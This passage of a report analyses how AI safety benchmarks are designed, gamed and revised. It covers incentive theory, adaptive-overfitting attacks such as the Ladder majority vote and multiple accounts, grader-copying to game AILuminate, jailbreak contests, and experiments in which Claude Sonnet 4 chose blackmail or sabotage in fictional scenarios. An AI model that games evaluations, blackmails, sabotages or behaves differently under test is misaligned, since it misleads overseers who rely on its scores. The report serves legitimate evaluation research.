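Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best strength for the reward. With the costs above and no chance error in the test, it is V₁ − cV₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the benefits to other people of one more unit of effort on the tested and untested tasks. If both benefits are 3, the best reward is 1.5 when the tasks compete and 4.5 when they complement each other. If the tasks compete and effort on the untested task is worth twice as much as effort on the tested one, the best reward is zero. Chance error is a reason to weaken the reward further, because companies dislike staking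 money on a noisy result.

Sometimes it is best to give no reward for a test result, even when the test is accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder whose work is worthless without care, which the homeowner can't measure. If the builder can shift attention freely between care and speed, any bonus for finishing on time will lead him to neglect care entirely. Car safety is rarely so extreme, partly because legal minimums limit how far a manufacturer can neglect other kinds of protection. However, no such minimum covered the corners.

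They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI developer could have one team work on published test suites and another look for failures those suites don't cover, without judging the second team by test scores.

### Many companies and many test items

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks, which usually weight every item equally. For a benchmark with one item, they derive a weight of xw / (x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily developers can improve on it, s is the noise in its score and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If w is 1 and x is 4, raising rs from 1 to 4 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5.

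Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve each item in a standard set of capability questions. For half of the items it was supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), and for only 14% it was more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). Weighting every item equally would therefore steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. They measured social value by what workers want from AI, which leaves out safety, so a safety test suite would need different weights.

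Many companies can end up with the same weakness when they all neglect the same thing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who have different strengths, divide their spending among several capabilities, and face the same evaluation. Competition for customers can encourage developers to differ, but a shared leaderboard can give them all a reason to invest in the same things.

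Some effort raises a score without improving anything. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes a contest in which participants split their time between creative work, which the organiser values, and mechanical work that inflates the score. They do too much of the mechanical work because AI has made it easy. Lifting a crash dummy's arm clear of its rib is similar if it improves the reading but protects nobody.

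### Announcing what the test will cover

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared exams with speed traps. Suppose the police can patrol only a few miles of a long road. If they keep the location secret and the perceived risk of a fine is too small to deter drivers, everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing the location would at least slow drivers down there. But if the risk is large enough to deter them, secrecy slows them down along the whole road. Similarly, students who find learning hard learn more when the school announces exactly what the exam covers, while a vaguer standard can get students who learn easily to study the whole subject.

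The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose a product has ten possible weaknesses and the tester can check only two. Each failed check costs the manufacturer $30 million in lost profit. If the tester announces the two checks, the manufacturer fixes those weaknesses, provided each fix costs less than $30 million, and ignores the other eight. If the tester instead picks two at random once the product is on sale, each weakness has a 20% chance of being checked, so fixing it saves the manufacturer $6 million on average.

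Under random checks, fixing a weakness is worth $6 million to the manufacturer, so it fixes nothing if each fix takes a $10 million structural redesign, and fixes all ten weaknesses if each takes a $1 million patch. For a car, the patch might be a change to the braking software, and for an AI model it might be some extra training examples for one type of request. The tester can also announce one check and pick the other at random from the remaining nine, which makes fixing a weakness covered by those nine worth about $3.3 million.

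| Tester's policy | Weaknesses fixed at $10 million each | Weaknesses fixed at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Announce both checks | 2 | 2 |
| Announce one, pick one at random | 1 | 10 |
| Pick both at random | 0 | 10 |

Random checks can also lead to costly redesigns if the expected penalty is high enough. If a failure cost $60 million, or if the tester could check four weaknesses, each fix would be worth $12 million and the manufacturer would make all ten redesigns.

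The example assumes that each fix removes only one weakness. If a single redesign removed all ten, announcing any one check would be enough to get them all fixed. The example also assumes that the manufacturer knows which ten weaknesses the tester might check. A secret test can reveal a weakness that no manufacturer has thought of, but it can't give manufacturers a reason to fix that weakness beforehand.

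A tester with a small budget can also concentrate on different weaknesses at different times. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) found in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that short periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. A safety tester could similarly announce two new checks each cycle, giving a manufacturer a reason to make all ten redesigns over five cycles. The tester would have to bring back old checks from time to time, since the manufacturer might drop a fix once its check ended.

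### How repeated tries wear out a test

A score can also become misleading because developers have learned which items a test contains. This is a greater risk for AI than for cars. IIHS usually rates a car model from a single crash, but an AI developer can run thousands of versions of an AI model through the same test suite.

Suppose a test uses a sample of 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the millions that people might ask. A model that would get half of all the questions right will get about half of the sample right, give or take a percentage point. This holds only if nobody used the sample to build or choose the model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that when a developer designs the next version in response to earlier scores, that version is no longer independent of the sample.

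The size of the problem depends on how the developer chooses what to submit. If the developer chooses all k models in advance and tests them on n items, the largest gap between a model's score and its true success rate grows roughly as √(log k / n), where log is the natural logarithm. If the developer can use each score to design the next model, the gap can grow as √(k / n) in the worst case. With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, these formulas give about 0.026 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

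*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces the faster growth. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer among those lists for each question. On a test of 10,000 questions, the kept lists average only about 50.4%, but the majority vote combines their small advantages and would score about 57%. It would still score only 50% on new questions. The best single list out of the 1,000 would score about 51.6% on the test. Both scores exceed 50% by less than the formulas give, because the formulas describe how fast errors can grow, not their exact size.

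Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a contestant can get only about 50 new scores, however many models they submit. The worst-case error then scales with the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

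| Tries on 10,000 items | Models fixed in advance | Adaptive tries, exact scores | Adaptive tries, Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0.097 |

In these figures, the worst-case error rises steeply with more tries when the tester publishes exact scores, and slowly under the Ladder. The figures leave out constants, so they can't show which method is best for ten tries.

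Dwork and colleagues propose another way to limit feedback. The developer scores a model on the training data, and the tester confirms only whether its score on the hidden items is close. If it isn't, the tester gives the hidden-item score with random noise added. Limiting feedback works because it reduces how much the hidden items can influence the developer. Ten yes-or-no replies can form only 1,024 different sequences, so a developer with a fixed strategy can end up with at most 1,024 different models. The tester can allow for those as if the developer had chosen them all in advance.

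The protection weakens if a contestant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, for a given accuracy, the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company that submitted models under ten names would have a similar advantage.

### Why real submitters do less damage

In a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 public test items. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, meaning that few scores were inflated by learning about those particular items. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 Kaggle competitions.

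One reason is that most contestants are trying to build a good model rather than decode the answers. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives error limits for such contestants that fall between those for the fixed case and the worst case. Many contestants may also look only at whether their latest model clearly beats their best one. If so, Blum and Hardt point out, they use about as much information as the Ladder would give them.

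Contestants also submit similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that a typical pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Chance tends to help or hurt similar models on the same items, so testing another one adds little risk of a misleading score. By this reasoning, a test could support about four times as many models, provided they are fixed in advance. But the similarity is also a safety concern, because models that make the same mistakes may share a weakness.

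*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) shows that reusing a test causes less overfitting in the worst case when each item has many possible answers. A test with only two answers, such as labeling a request "safe" or "dangerous", lacks that protection.

All these results assume that developers can't see the correct answers. Developers who can see the answers can train a model on them directly, and then none of these formulas limits the gap. Even a test that nobody has overfitted measures performance only on the kinds of items it contains.

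### Failures without gaming or luck

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional kind, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, and in the adversarial kind, people with other aims exploit the measure. The results above largely cover these two. The extremal and causal kinds can occur even when an honest company faces a large, secret test.

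Extremal failures happen when a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a rear seat belt can safely give way only up to a limit. Similarly, an AI model that refuses more requests may become safer at first, but then start refusing people who need urgent medical advice.

Causal failures happen when a measure and a goal move together for some other reason, so changing the measure doesn't have the expected effect on the goal. For instance, cars with good side ratings also had fewer frontal deaths, perhaps partly because they were newer. A manufacturer that strengthened only the sides of an old model shouldn't expect the same reduction in frontal deaths.

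El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether pushing a score higher becomes useless or harmful depends on how common very large gaps between score and goal are. If such gaps are not rare enough, the highest scores can come mostly from the gap, and raising them further can make the true outcome worse. Testers would find this hard to judge in advance because a modest number of products may include none with a very large gap.

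### Secrecy, sampling and the timing of revisions

Testers can keep secret the kinds of failure they check for, the individual test items, or both. Lazear's argument supports announcing the kinds of failure when fixes are expensive, while the statistical argument supports hiding the items. The makers of an AI safety test suite can do both by announcing that it covers dangerous medical advice, which gives developers a reason to make costly improvements, and keeping the prompts secret. Crash programmes can separate the two less easily, because a configuration such as a 25% overlap is both the kind of failure and the test item.

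Random sampling spreads effort more evenly. In the example of competing tasks, suppose the rating programme tosses a coin to decide which crash to reward. Each task then earns an extra 1.5 on average, and a manufacturer that doesn't mind risk puts 5 units of effort into each crash instead of 8 into one and 2 into the other, so the total stays at 10. This works because the manufacturer can adjust its effort in small steps. When a fix is all or nothing, Lazear's argument applies, and a small chance of a test may have no effect.

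The statistics suggest timing revisions by the number of tries instead of by years. When submitters see exact scores, the worst-case error after k adaptive tries on n items is about √(k/n). On a 10,000-item test, that allows about 100 tries if the tester wants to keep the error within 0.1, or 25 to keep it within 0.05. Ordinary submitters could probably make many more tries before causing that much error. Once the tries are used up, the tester can bring in new items of the same kind without warning, but a new kind of test that requires costly redesign still needs an early announcement.

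The multitask model gives a different reason to revise a test. As cars get better at protecting people in a tested crash, further effort on that crash saves fewer lives, so the best reward for it falls. Field data can show when an untested crash has become more important. But revising a test constantly doesn't guarantee steady progress. In a dynamic benchmark, testers keep adding items that the latest models fail. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds.

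Theory can't settle whether c is positive or negative for a particular AI safety problem. Training a model to handle one set of dangerous prompts might make it safer on others, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Researchers have to find out by testing the same model on both the trained prompts and the others, before and after the training. Theory also can't supply the list of failures from which a tester should sample. None of these theoretical models includes a product that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as an AI model might.

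## Shared AI safety test suites: how they are built, graded and revised

AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a well-documented shared AI safety test suite. MLCommons grew out of a project that measured how fast computers run AI, and its board includes people from companies and universities. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization had tested 109 models with the AILuminate family of benchmarks by May 2026.

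### From proof of concept to AILuminate

MLCommons released version 0.5 in 2024 as a proof of concept. It had 43,090 test items but covered only seven of 13 hazard categories. Its makers produced the items by inserting different phrases into the same sentence patterns. Ten patterns and 100 phrases give 1,000 items, but a model that handles a phrase safely in one pattern will often do so in the other nine. A large count can therefore exaggerate how much a test covers. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers listed the flaws that could give users "a false sense of safety", and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on them for the next version.

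*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test suite, which MLCommons launched in December 2024. It has 24,000 new prompts, 2,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three contractors, chosen from more than 25 candidates, each wrote about a third of the prompts. Half of the prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something dangerous. The other half imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. None of the prompts imitate a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

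MLCommons randomly divided the prompts into two sets of 12,000. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is open to anyone. They are not supposed to see the official set, which determines the grades. Because the split was random, a model that does much better on the practice set than on the official set may have been tuned to the practice prompts. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, the rates for the two sets would rarely differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points by chance. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

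Some developers still receive the hidden prompts whenever the test runs, because MLCommons reaches their models through the developers' own servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. IIHS doesn't have this problem, because a car maker learns nothing new about the barrier when a car hits it.

### How the grader works and errs

The grader's rules allow an answer to describe a chemical weapon, for example, but not to help anyone make one. Medical, legal, financial and election advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is accurate. A model could recommend the wrong dose of a drug and still pass if it told the user to check with a doctor.

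Several AI models judge each answer together, so that no one company's model can favour its own products. MLCommons trained some of them on answers labelled by majority vote among three human raters. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their votes, because a developer who had a copy of the grader could build it into a product and block every answer it would fail. The product would then get a perfect score even if its underlying model still produced unsafe answers.

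MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it often flags safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider this the largest source of error they have observed. A model's margin of error can span more than one grade.

The grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If that score is 2% unsafe answers, or 240 of the 12,000 official prompts, the grades are as follows.

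| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

False alarms make models look more alike. Ghosh and colleagues argue that they do limited damage to the grades because they affect the reference too, which is partly right. Suppose the grader catches every unsafe answer and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A model with 60 unsafe answers, a quarter of the reference's 240, would get about 179 flags, and the reference would get about 358. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to just over 0.5, and the model would drop from Very Good to Good. A perfectly safe model would get 120 flags, ten times the limit for Excellent.

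A relative scale saturates more slowly than the fixed limits IIHS uses, because the standard tightens as small downloadable models improve, without any new prompts. But a relative grade can hide a weakness that models share. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts about fraud, another model that does the same is rated Good on fraud. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and no model had earned that grade when MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models had Good or Very Good ratings in ordinary use.

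### Rules for developers and changes between versions

AILuminate counts only unsafe answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. MLCommons therefore bars developers from tuning a model to refuse whole topics from the hazard list. A developer that advertises a grade must state the test version and sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, safety filters and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Results from a superseded version must carry a warning that they are obsolete. MLCommons can permanently ban a developer for breaking the rules, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations. IIHS has a simpler check because it buys most of its test cars from dealers.

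Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). When MLCommons described the main safety test in June 2026, it still covered only exchanges of one prompt and one answer, so it did not test for hazards that build up over a long conversation.

A separate test covers jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons found that none of 39 models scored as well against jailbreaks as on the ordinary test. It had planned a full version of the jailbreak test for early 2026, but the test was still a draft in June. MLCommons warns that the draft's grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions, and it publishes the results without naming the models.

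### Government institutes and independent evaluators

Other testers have made different choices about secrecy. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) at Stanford combined five existing public benchmarks and tested 24 models on all of them. They wanted results that people could compare. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Outsiders can check a test whose items are public, but developers can also train their models on those items.

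Kaiyom and colleagues contrast this with the UK government's AI safety institute, which had published results for five models without naming them. A government has good reason to hide questions about weapons, since the questions may be dangerous. Hiding the models' names is harder to justify in a rating, because buyers can't compare anonymous products.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a chemistry benchmark built by the company Scale AI. Experts from the US government and its AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories.

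The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory government tests before release. The evaluator could not block a model's release, and a developer could release the model if the tests overran a deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on how many staff the government hired. The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

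Two independent evaluators were publishing results for named models in late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its items private and draws new attacks from public contests. In a November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with one of its own. Unlike AILuminate, the index also includes harmless requests and lowers a model's score for refusing them.

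| Tester | Secrecy of items | Who runs the test | Published results | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, main safety test | Half for practice, half hidden | MLCommons | Grades for named models | Numbered versions, old results marked obsolete |
| UK institute, 2024 | Little information for outsiders | The institute | Scores for five unnamed models | Hard for outsiders to follow |
| HELM Safety | Public | Stanford researchers | Scores for 24 named models | Numbered versions |
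| Gray Swan | Private | Gray Swan | All results, by named model | Numbered benchmarks and a public log of changes |
| Artificial Analysis | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Artificial Analysis | Scores for named models | Later versions to add more kinds of harm |

None of these testers has a fixed revision cycle like Euro NCAP's three-year one. This lets them react quickly, but it gives developers less notice of what the next version will require.

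Having many suites does not guarantee wide coverage. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models for the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score. The benchmarks overlap, like the crash programmes that all used the same 40% barrier. However, a test that adds little to a comparison between models may still reveal a weakness they all share.

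### What the 2026 review found

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of these tests. The researchers searched the literature and found 210 benchmarks concerned with preventing or reducing harm from AI. They coded each one by hand for the risks it covers, how it measures them and how it connects to real harm. Because the coding relied on human judgement, they advise treating the counts as trends.

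Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known problems with fixed triggers, such as a list of existing jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of problem, and just two look for problems nobody had anticipated. The small-overlap crash would have been a new example of a known kind of problem, at least to anyone who had read Volvo's work. Only 72 benchmarks come with a clear statement of the risks they cover.

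Yu and colleagues also object to how the tests measure harm. In 166 benchmarks, the main result is a simple pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their scale. AILuminate shares some of these limits, since it grades single answers as safe or unsafe, but it publishes a long list of its weaknesses.

In their review, Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. To make benchmarks more exact, they want benchmark makers to state what a test leaves out, define each harm, justify any scale of severity and record the precise version of every model and grader. They also recommend open-ended searches for new failures, including known machine learning problems that safety tests tend to omit, and revisions with input from the people a model affects. When testers use a score to judge real-world risk, Yu and colleagues want them to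 report uncertainty and add a safety margin, as engineers do.

Another recommendation is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of the conversations, and those about sexual content made up 5.93%. Multiplying the rates gives about 1 unsafe answer about self-harm and about 900 about sexual content per 100,000 conversations. The review's table lists 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The weighting also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

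### The case for crash-testing AI

Several writers want to go beyond individual benchmarks and copy the institutions that rate cars. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Frazier (2023) calls for "information before regulation", arguing that regulators can't write good rules while AI companies hold nearly all the relevant information. He proposes a body that, like IIHS, would keep developing new tests, hire leading experts and earn enough public trust to criticise companies. Its funding could come from AI insurers, a trust set up by the largest developers or a public source outside the normal budget process. Frazier concedes that car crashes are immediate and visible, whereas some harms from AI may take years to appear.

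In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend that insurers set up or support a research body similar to IIHS. It would study failures that could hit many customers at once and develop shared ways to prevent them. They worry mainly that one defect could produce widespread claims, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also argue that insurers should use test scores to help set prices rather than wait for loss records, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

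In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. He objects to letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, and compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies that gave lenient grades before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that IIHS "stays honest because insurers have money at stake".

Supporters sometimes overstate the precedent's success. IIHS rated its first car in 1995, so its ratings can explain very little of the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Yet Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* credits the ratings, along with IIHS's lobbying for airbags, with contributing to that fall.

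In May 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and games for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute modelled on crash-test ratings (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute plans to test the AI products that children use most, publish the results for parents and give developers tests they can run themselves. Its budget is $20 million a year (Duffy, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) argues for the institute by comparing the care that goes into children's pyjamas with the lack of it for chatbots.

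### No agreed measure of harm

Crash researchers can compare ratings with deaths, but AI testers have no such common unit of harm. AILuminate's overall score gives every unsafe answer the same weight, so helping someone make a nerve agent counts as much as giving a stock tip without a disclaimer. The separate grades for each hazard do show the difference.

One reply is to test only for harms that almost everyone condemns, as Artificial Analysis does in its index, which leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now. Another is to score models in a unit that requires no moral ranking, such as dollars. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had their safeguards broken for under $300 each, while the safeguards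 on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

Yu and colleagues show how a tester might estimate the financial cost of a failure rate. Suppose a service handles 3.6 million requests a year, 1% of them are attempts to extract copyrighted material, and 0.6% of those attempts succeed, producing 216 infringing answers. If 0.2% of those answers lead to legal claims averaging about $31,600 each, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. Every figure is a rough guess, but a tester can use the calculation to see which guesses matter.

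Insurers would normally supply better figures from their claims, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claim histories for AI agents don't yet exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that many insurers are excluding AI from their policies, partly because they can't see which models their customers use. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they could charge more when they have little evidence. He accepts that no private insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

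That shows whether insurers could set a price, but not whether the price would be right. IIHS could check its grades against decades of death records. If insurers base premiums on test scores because they have no claims data, a misleading score will lead to the wrong premium, and nobody will find out until the losses arrive.

### Models that change after the test

One crash test can cover a car for years because the car's structure stays the same. Duffy points out that AI models can gain new abilities and new risks every week or month. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also change the model's behaviour with a new system prompt.

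This objection is easier to answer than the last, because testing a model doesn't destroy it. Between 10 and 18 November 2026, Gray Swan published reports on five new models from Google and OpenAI. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that choosing test items well could cut the cost of some benchmarks by 97% to 99%, which would make frequent retests affordable. Their method can also detect when a developer has swapped the model behind a service. MLCommons treats a model with a new system prompt as untested, a strict rule that leaves many products without a valid grade.

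### Developers who fund or help run the tests

AI developers are closer to these tests than car makers are to IIHS. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the MLCommons working group, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could have their models included in the first results. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products it tests.

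It replies that the institute alone controls its standards and results, and that nobody who currently works for a funder can sit on its advisory board. Common Sense Media has also given funders' products bad ratings. It called ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media’s Youth AI Safety Institute*. That is encouraging, but Common Sense Media was rating chatbots before it launched the institute, so its record can't show how the institute will behave once it depends on funders' money.

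Involving developers also has benefits, because they know more than outsiders about how their models fail. The danger is greatest when they influence which hazards are included or how strict the grades are. Keeping the prompts hidden does not protect against this, because the bias would be in the test's design. Euro NCAP also relies on manufacturers' simulations, but it checks them with its own physical tests.

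### Few buyers who can act on a grade

A family can choose among dozens of cars, but a business that wants a leading AI model has only a few suppliers. Many people use whichever model their employer or an app has chosen. Weil adds that much of the danger falls on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so customers have little reason to pay to protect them.

The car market suggests that this need not be fatal, because manufacturers responded to ratings much more than buyers did. A few large customers might have a similar effect on AI developers. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could favour suppliers that meet good private standards, and insurers could ask which standards customers have met before covering them.

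Such customers may want a grade for the company as well as for the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on matters such as governance and risk assessment. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades could help a government choose a supplier it will use for several years, but a parent deciding whether to allow a particular chatbot would still need a test of that chatbot.

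## Experiments and incident reports: whether AI safety scores hold outside the test

IIHS could expose one-sided reinforcement by crashing the other side of the car. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to test it on items its developer could not have prepared for, such as new questions, reworded ones or translations. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Most models did somewhat worse on the new items, a few did much worse, and some did equally well.

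A lower score on new items can have several causes. Suppose a model passes 97% of a suite's items on unsafe food, including one about rice left out overnight, but only 80% of a new set. It may have trained on the published items, so it answers correctly about rice but fails when the same question is about pasta. Its developer may have tuned it to the suite's style, so it handles short, direct questions but fails when the same questions come late in a long conversation. Or the new items may be harder, and the drop is not a result of designing to the test.

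To separate these causes, researchers could write one new set of items in the old style and another in a different style, and match both to the old items for difficulty. They could also include models released before the suite, which can't have trained on it. If the older models' scores drop as much as the newer ones', the new items are probably just harder. No published study has done all of this with leading models.

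### Training on copies of the test

The experiment most like the passenger-side test is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers used a test that gives a model a goal in a fictional workplace and a chance to reach it by unethical means. Claude Sonnet 4 took that chance 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. After they trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation, the rate fell only to 15%. With examples that also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

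That training worked on the test, but it did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit whose situations the training had not copied. The researchers then trained the model on very different material, conversations in which a human faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This training matched the best result from the copied scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audit.

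Anthropic also used the copied scenarios to train a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its low blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behavior in those situations, just as the RAV4's driver-side grade was a poor guide to how well the car protected passengers on the other side. The two Claude models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than this comparison. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it had little to gain from reporting that a good score had been misleading.

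The advice conversations show that safety training can carry over to situations it didn't cover, but it doesn't always. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents affected the models' behaviour in situations close to their content. But in tests where the models carried out tasks as agents, using tools, the results were indistinguishable from those of a model without the extra training.

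### The same models on old and new items

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety suite and tested 14 models on both versions in English. The same AI grader scored both versions, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

| Model | 2024 items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
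| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Scores fell by an average of 0.06 across all 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, but only because filters on the developers' servers blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Among the other 12 models, 51 of the 66 pairs kept their order. Kimi K2 was the main exception, dropping from second place to seventh.

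Harder items could explain much of the fall. The new set covers 21 more kinds of risk, and half of its prompts contain an addition meant to make refusal less likely. Llama 3 8B came out a few months before the 2024 suite, so it can't have trained on that suite's items, but its score still fell by 0.09. The scores of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 fell about twice as much, which may reflect tuning to the old items, though a comparison with only one older model is weak evidence.

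A second study, *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), compared a public leaderboard with newly generated prompts. The leaderboard's average safety score put two models in the same order as the new prompts did only about half the time, no better than chance. This was mostly because the average mixed two kinds of test. Seven of the leaderboard's nine safety tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two checked its output for harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests included, the two rankings agreed on about five pairs in six.

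The scores themselves still changed a great deal for some models. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0% and Llama 3.3 70B from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Claude 3.5 stayed at 99.3% and GPT-5 rose slightly. The researchers chose difficult prompts that divided models, which partly explains the lower scores. The uneven size of the falls is more informative, because it shows that models with almost identical scores on a saturated leaderboard performed very differently on harder prompts.

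Rankings changed less in another part of the same study, which measured how often models invent facts. The top four of 14 models kept the same order on the new questions.

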